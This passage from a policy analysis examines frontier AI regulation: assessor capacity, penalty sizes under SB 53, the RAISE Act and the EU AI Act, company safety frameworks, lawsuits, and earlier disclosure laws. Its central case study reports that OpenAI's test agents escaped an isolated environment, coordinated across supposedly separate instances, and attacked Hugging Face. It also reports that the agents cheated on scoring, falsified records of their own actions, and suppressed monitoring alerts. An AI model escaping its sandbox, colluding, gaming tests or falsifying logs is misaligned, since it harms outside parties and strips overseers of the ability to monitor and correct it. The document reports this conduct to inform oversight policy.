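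The industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so it can afford 50 salaries. Recruiting is harder, because people with the right skills can earn far more working for the developers. METR (2025) estimated that it would need about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work. The total, about $15 million, is 1.5 times CAISI's annual budget. Developers could pay into a common fund distributed by an independent body, which would let assessors offer better salaries without depending on any one company.

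Assessors could also save effort by reviewing a developer's most expensive experiments instead of repeating them, as OpenAI's reviewers did with gpt-oss, and by leaving ordinary auditors to check procedures. Anthropic is already working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Repeatable tests would ease the shortage, because a less experienced team could run them and a more experienced one could check a sample.

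The shortage of skilled assessors is therefore a good reason to assess the few largest developers and the most dangerous AI abilities first, but a weaker reason to let those developers assess themselves, since they employ many of the people the assessors need.

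## Does legal force change what companies do?

Outside assessors see only what a developer agrees to show them. A law can compel disclosure, but only if companies expect someone to enforce it. Until 2026 nobody could test this on frontier developers, because no law on frontier safety had enforceable penalties. Since then California has sued one developer and the European Union has begun asking formal questions.

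### What breaking the rules could cost

| Rules | Largest penalty | For a company with $30 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $900 million |
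| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won | About $20,000 |
| White House accord | None | Nothing |

The maximum penalty in Europe is about eleven days' revenue for this company, and in California it is less than 18 minutes' revenue. California's attorney general would have to prove 900 violations to reach $900 million. In New York it would take 301, because, as Gluck notes, the cap triples after the first violation.

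A large maximum fine doesn't deter much if companies think they will get away with it. Suppose releasing a model a month early is worth $200 million to a company. A 10% chance of the full Californian fine costs it $100,000 on average, and a 10% chance of the full European fine costs it $90 million, neither of which outweighs the gain. The fine alone would make the company wait only if it saw at least a 22% chance of paying the European maximum, and regulators rarely impose the maximum.

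Orders can cost more than fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can restrict access to a model as well as fine its developer. If the company earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, losing that market for two months would cost it $1 billion. New York's attorney general will be able to ask a court for an injunction, and California's attorney general has asked for one against OpenAI under older laws.

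Companies also have to worry about their own staff, who know things that regulators might not think to ask about. SB 53 and the AI Office's new reporting tool both give some employees a way to tell the authorities. Authorities can also use what employees say publicly. In the suit against OpenAI, the state quotes current and former employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

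Securities law, which was written to protect investors, is a less obvious source of pressure. A company that sells shares to the American public has to describe the material risks to its business in filings that anyone can read, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four non-profits, cites Anthropic's filing of 10 November, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

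### What companies did once the laws applied

Companies have responded to SB 53 most clearly by publishing new documents. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI's separate governance framework, described earlier, followed in May.

The state can enforce the framework that a company publishes under SB 53, but it may have no power over a separate voluntary policy. A cautious lawyer would therefore put as little as possible in the framework and leave the more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy. Companies had good reasons to separate the two, since a policy that mixes legal duties with aspirations is hard to follow. But whether SB 53 has made a promise enforceable may depend on which document contains it.

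Twelve companies had published frameworks by March 2025, before California passed SB 53, so it is hard to credit the law with their existence. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, which the law did not prevent. SB 53 requires companies to explain such changes, and Anthropic did so at length, but it had explained earlier changes too. The law's effect on timing should be easier to measure. Google and xAI published model cards weeks late in 2025, so a researcher could compare delays before and after January 2026, when late publication became illegal.

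OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was an early test of whether companies must follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI treated the coding model as having High cyber capability. The Midas Project, the watchdog that graded the Seoul commitments, read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards at that level against a model acting contrary to its developer's wishes. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so had broken SB 53. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, and said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

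OpenAI may well have intended its reading, but if ambiguity is a good defence, companies that write vague frameworks are safer than those that write clear ones. Contract law partly solves this problem, because courts often interpret an ambiguous term against whoever drafted it. Legislators could adopt the same rule for safety frameworks. Before 2026, the dispute would have affected only OpenAI's reputation, but now the attorney general could ask a judge to decide what the sentence means. However, a watchdog had to notice the problem first, which it could do only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's test results.

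Officials are more likely to learn something new from incident reports than from any other part of SB 53. California's Office of Emergency Services publishes its first summary of these reports in January 2027, so there is no official count yet. A low count could mean that few incidents happened, that companies didn't report them, or that the law's narrow definition excluded them.

In Europe, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. It also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, recalls the earlier supervision as very cooperative and thinks the office now expects companies to have their documentation ready. The office has also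 appointed a lead scientific adviser to help it test models.

These requests are a first step, and the office may struggle to use its stronger powers because its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Even a questionnaire can change behaviour, though, because a company that must answer in writing, and knows a false answer could bring a fine, will probably check what its own teams have been doing.

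### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is the best test so far of what law adds. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

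OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, about ten days after the attack began. It said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). In a longer report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

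OpenAI also let in outside investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at the company's offices over three visits. Two of the investigators work for METR, and the third was on contract from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they admit were often unreliable.

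Their investigation made the incident look less like one model's accident. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Some recognised that it was outside their task and took part anyway. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, whereas Hugging Face thought they were trying to find the answers. Restricting access to the answers wouldn't stop agents that were looking for something else. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records examined contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. This is worrying for anyone who monitors agents by reading such records.

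OpenAI set the period under investigation at 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on the last week. They did not examine earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the company's investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report notes. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

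The investigators also acknowledge a problem with voluntary investigations. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in again, and they say this affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of access wouldn't have this concern, because they wouldn't need an invitation.

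The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR wants independent investigators to study questions such as whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower inquiry could publish the basic facts sooner. One commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted companies to give investigators the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has, and to be legally required to do so if necessary.

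The NTSB is also a good model because it investigates air crashes but can't fine anyone, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Airlines therefore have less reason to hide things from it, while victims can still sue using other evidence. Legislators could apply the same rules to AI investigators, which would also reduce the risk that companies test less because they fear liability.

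### What each set of rules would have required

| Rules | Status in July 2026 | Would OpenAI have had to report the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Only if the agents' deception met a demanding test |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Same test, with a shorter deadline |
| European code | OpenAI had signed, but the Commission couldn't yet impose fines | Probably, for any model on the EU market |
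| White House accord | Not yet signed | No, the text contains no reporting duty |

Whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack depends on details that the public learned only from the investigation. Because nobody was killed or hurt, the attack would have to count as a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. The falsified records are some evidence of that. The exception for tests meant to provoke such deception might not apply, because this test was designed to measure hacking. But the state would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, on a small scale, to pass a test. A company that has to decide within 15 days whether to report will often not know enough to settle such questions, and the current definition allows it not to report when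 it is in doubt.

New York uses the same definition but gives companies 72 hours to report. Under the European code, the attack would probably be a serious cybersecurity breach, which a company must report within five days. If OpenAI had learned of the attack on 16 July, a plausible date, the deadlines would have been 19 July in New York, 21 July in Europe and 31 July in California.

The European duty also has a gap, because the AI Act's duties begin when a developer puts a model on the European market. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one used only inside OpenAI, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report about the internal model. The distinction between released and internal models makes little sense to the company whose servers the agents attacked.

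The accord would have applied most directly to the cause of the attack, since its first layer of controls is supposed to stop models from accessing systems "in unintended ways". An auditor under the accord might have noticed the flawed test environment. But if OpenAI had ignored the auditor, people outside the company might not have found out.

### The lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, brought the first suit on 29 September. The suit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing someone to access them, without permission. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

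LASST relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops a developer from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the provision. Even without that defense available to OpenAI, LASST has to prove that the company acted *knowingly*, which is difficult if it found out days later. The computer crime law also gives the right to sue mainly to the owners of the affected computers, so LASST, a law group, may have trouble showing that it can sue.

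California filed a much more important case on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them without adequate safeguards and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring.

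The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The first forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second deals with harm to rights that a community shares, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. Neither law requires the state to show that the attack meets SB 53's definition of an incident. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

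The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and remove the danger. It also wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total would depend far more on how the court counts violations than on the amount set for each one. If each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI has admitted counted as one violation, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, about seven minutes' revenue for the company in the earlier example. But a court could instead count every misleading statement, or every customer who saw one. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

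OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. The first point has some force, since Anthropic and Google have admitted to similar break-ins. It is a weak legal defence, because one company's violation doesn't excuse another's, but it is a better argument for rules that bind all developers.

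The non-profits' November suit targets the whole industry, naming Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. The plaintiffs list other incidents involving AI agents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. They argue that the companies can't control their systems and "must be stopped". This demand goes well beyond disclosure, and a judge may doubt that a consumer protection law is the right tool for stopping an industry. The law also requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property themselves.

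A coalition of 15 states has also demanded transparency from OpenAI about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and at least eight had already sued the company over harm from its chatbot.

California's case was less than three weeks old in early December, and such cases can take many years. Several Californian counties and cities used public nuisance law against makers of lead paint in a case that began in 2000. In 2019, the companies agreed to pay $305 million.

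The investigation has already led OpenAI to tell the state more than it had told the public, however. Bonta's office served the company with a subpoena on 30 September. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators by mid-November that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. So about two thirds of the incidents came out only once the state could compel answers, and without that power the public would have had to rely on the figure of 27. That share is uncertain because the state and the company may count differently. Some of the undisclosed incidents may also have been minor, and Bonta complains that OpenAI still refuses to provide details.

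### When disclosure laws worked elsewhere

Other industries have a much longer record. The best-known example is the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, after the Bhopal disaster. American factories must report every year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures by factory. The law that created the inventory sets no limit on emissions. King and Lenox used the inventory's data to test the chemical industry's promises.

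Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999. Investors seem to have been part of the reason. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News*, from 1995, found that companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation*, from 1997, found that the companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

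Some of the improvement was on paper only. Factories estimate their own releases, and Hamilton and Scott de Marchi later found that the reported cuts in lead and nitric acid were larger than the government's air monitors could confirm. Factories also don't have to report a chemical if they use less than a set amount of it. Lori Bennear calculated that up to 40% of the decline in Massachusetts might reflect factories that had dropped below the threshold and stopped reporting. Frontier AI laws have similar weak points. Companies describe their own tests, and what gets reported depends on the compute threshold and the definition of an incident.

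A study of American mines helps separate the effects of publicity from the effects of law. The mines already had to follow safety rules, and a government website listed their violations. In 2010 Congress made mine owners listed on the stock market repeat this information in their financial reports. Hans Christensen and colleagues found that citations then fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%, compared with other mines. The information was already public, so putting it in front of investors seems to have made the difference. The mines also became slightly less productive.

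The other study, by Bennear and Sheila Olmstead, compared drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts after Congress required suppliers to report annually to their customers. The larger suppliers, which had to mail the reports to people's homes, cut their violations by 30–44% as a result. They already had a legal duty to provide clean water, but apparently took it more seriously once their customers received a list of failures.

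Early evidence that mandatory disclosure works can be wrong, as it was for restaurant hygiene grades. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their grades in 1998, and a well-known study estimated that this reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that an earlier salmonella outbreak had distorted the comparison. When they used better data, they found no benefit.

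In the successful cases, companies had to report the same numbers every year, readers could compare them, and people who mattered to the company paid attention. SB 53 provides much less of this. Each company writes its framework and risk summaries in its own way, and the state's yearly incident report won't name anyone. A closer equivalent would be a table showing how often each developer's agents got around their controls and how many hours those agents had run. Without the hours, a company that used more agents or monitored them better would look worse than a careless rival.

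### Law or publicity?

OpenAI's behaviour after the July attack could be read as evidence that publicity is enough to change what companies do. It disclosed the attack before anyone had sued, and it brought in outside investigators without being ordered to. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may have been self-interested, since a stronger law would also bind OpenAI's rivals, but no court had required it.

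But Hugging Face already knew about the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret for long. A legal power to demand answers seems to matter most for things that nobody outside a company can find out, because publicity puts little pressure on the company over those. The 80 losses of control are the best example so far. OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts is harder to classify. It came days after the subpoena, but journalists were also looking closely at the company at the time, so either the subpoena or the press attention could explain it.

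Law and publicity also depend on each other. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex because the company had published its framework, and the accusation was more serious because the framework had legal force. Similarly, the Toxics Release Inventory worked largely through newspapers and investors, who would have had nothing to react to without the law.

None of this is evidence that legal force has made frontier models safer. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months and the European Commission has had its powers for four, while the New York and Illinois laws haven't started. It is too early to conclude much from the absence of a large fine. The first fines under the EU's Digital Markets Act, against Apple and Meta in April 2025, came more than a year after the companies had to comply. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission took two years from opening proceedings against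 X to fining it in December 2025. If the AI Office works at a similar speed, its first fine could come in 2027 or 2028, and by then the developer will have replaced the model several times.
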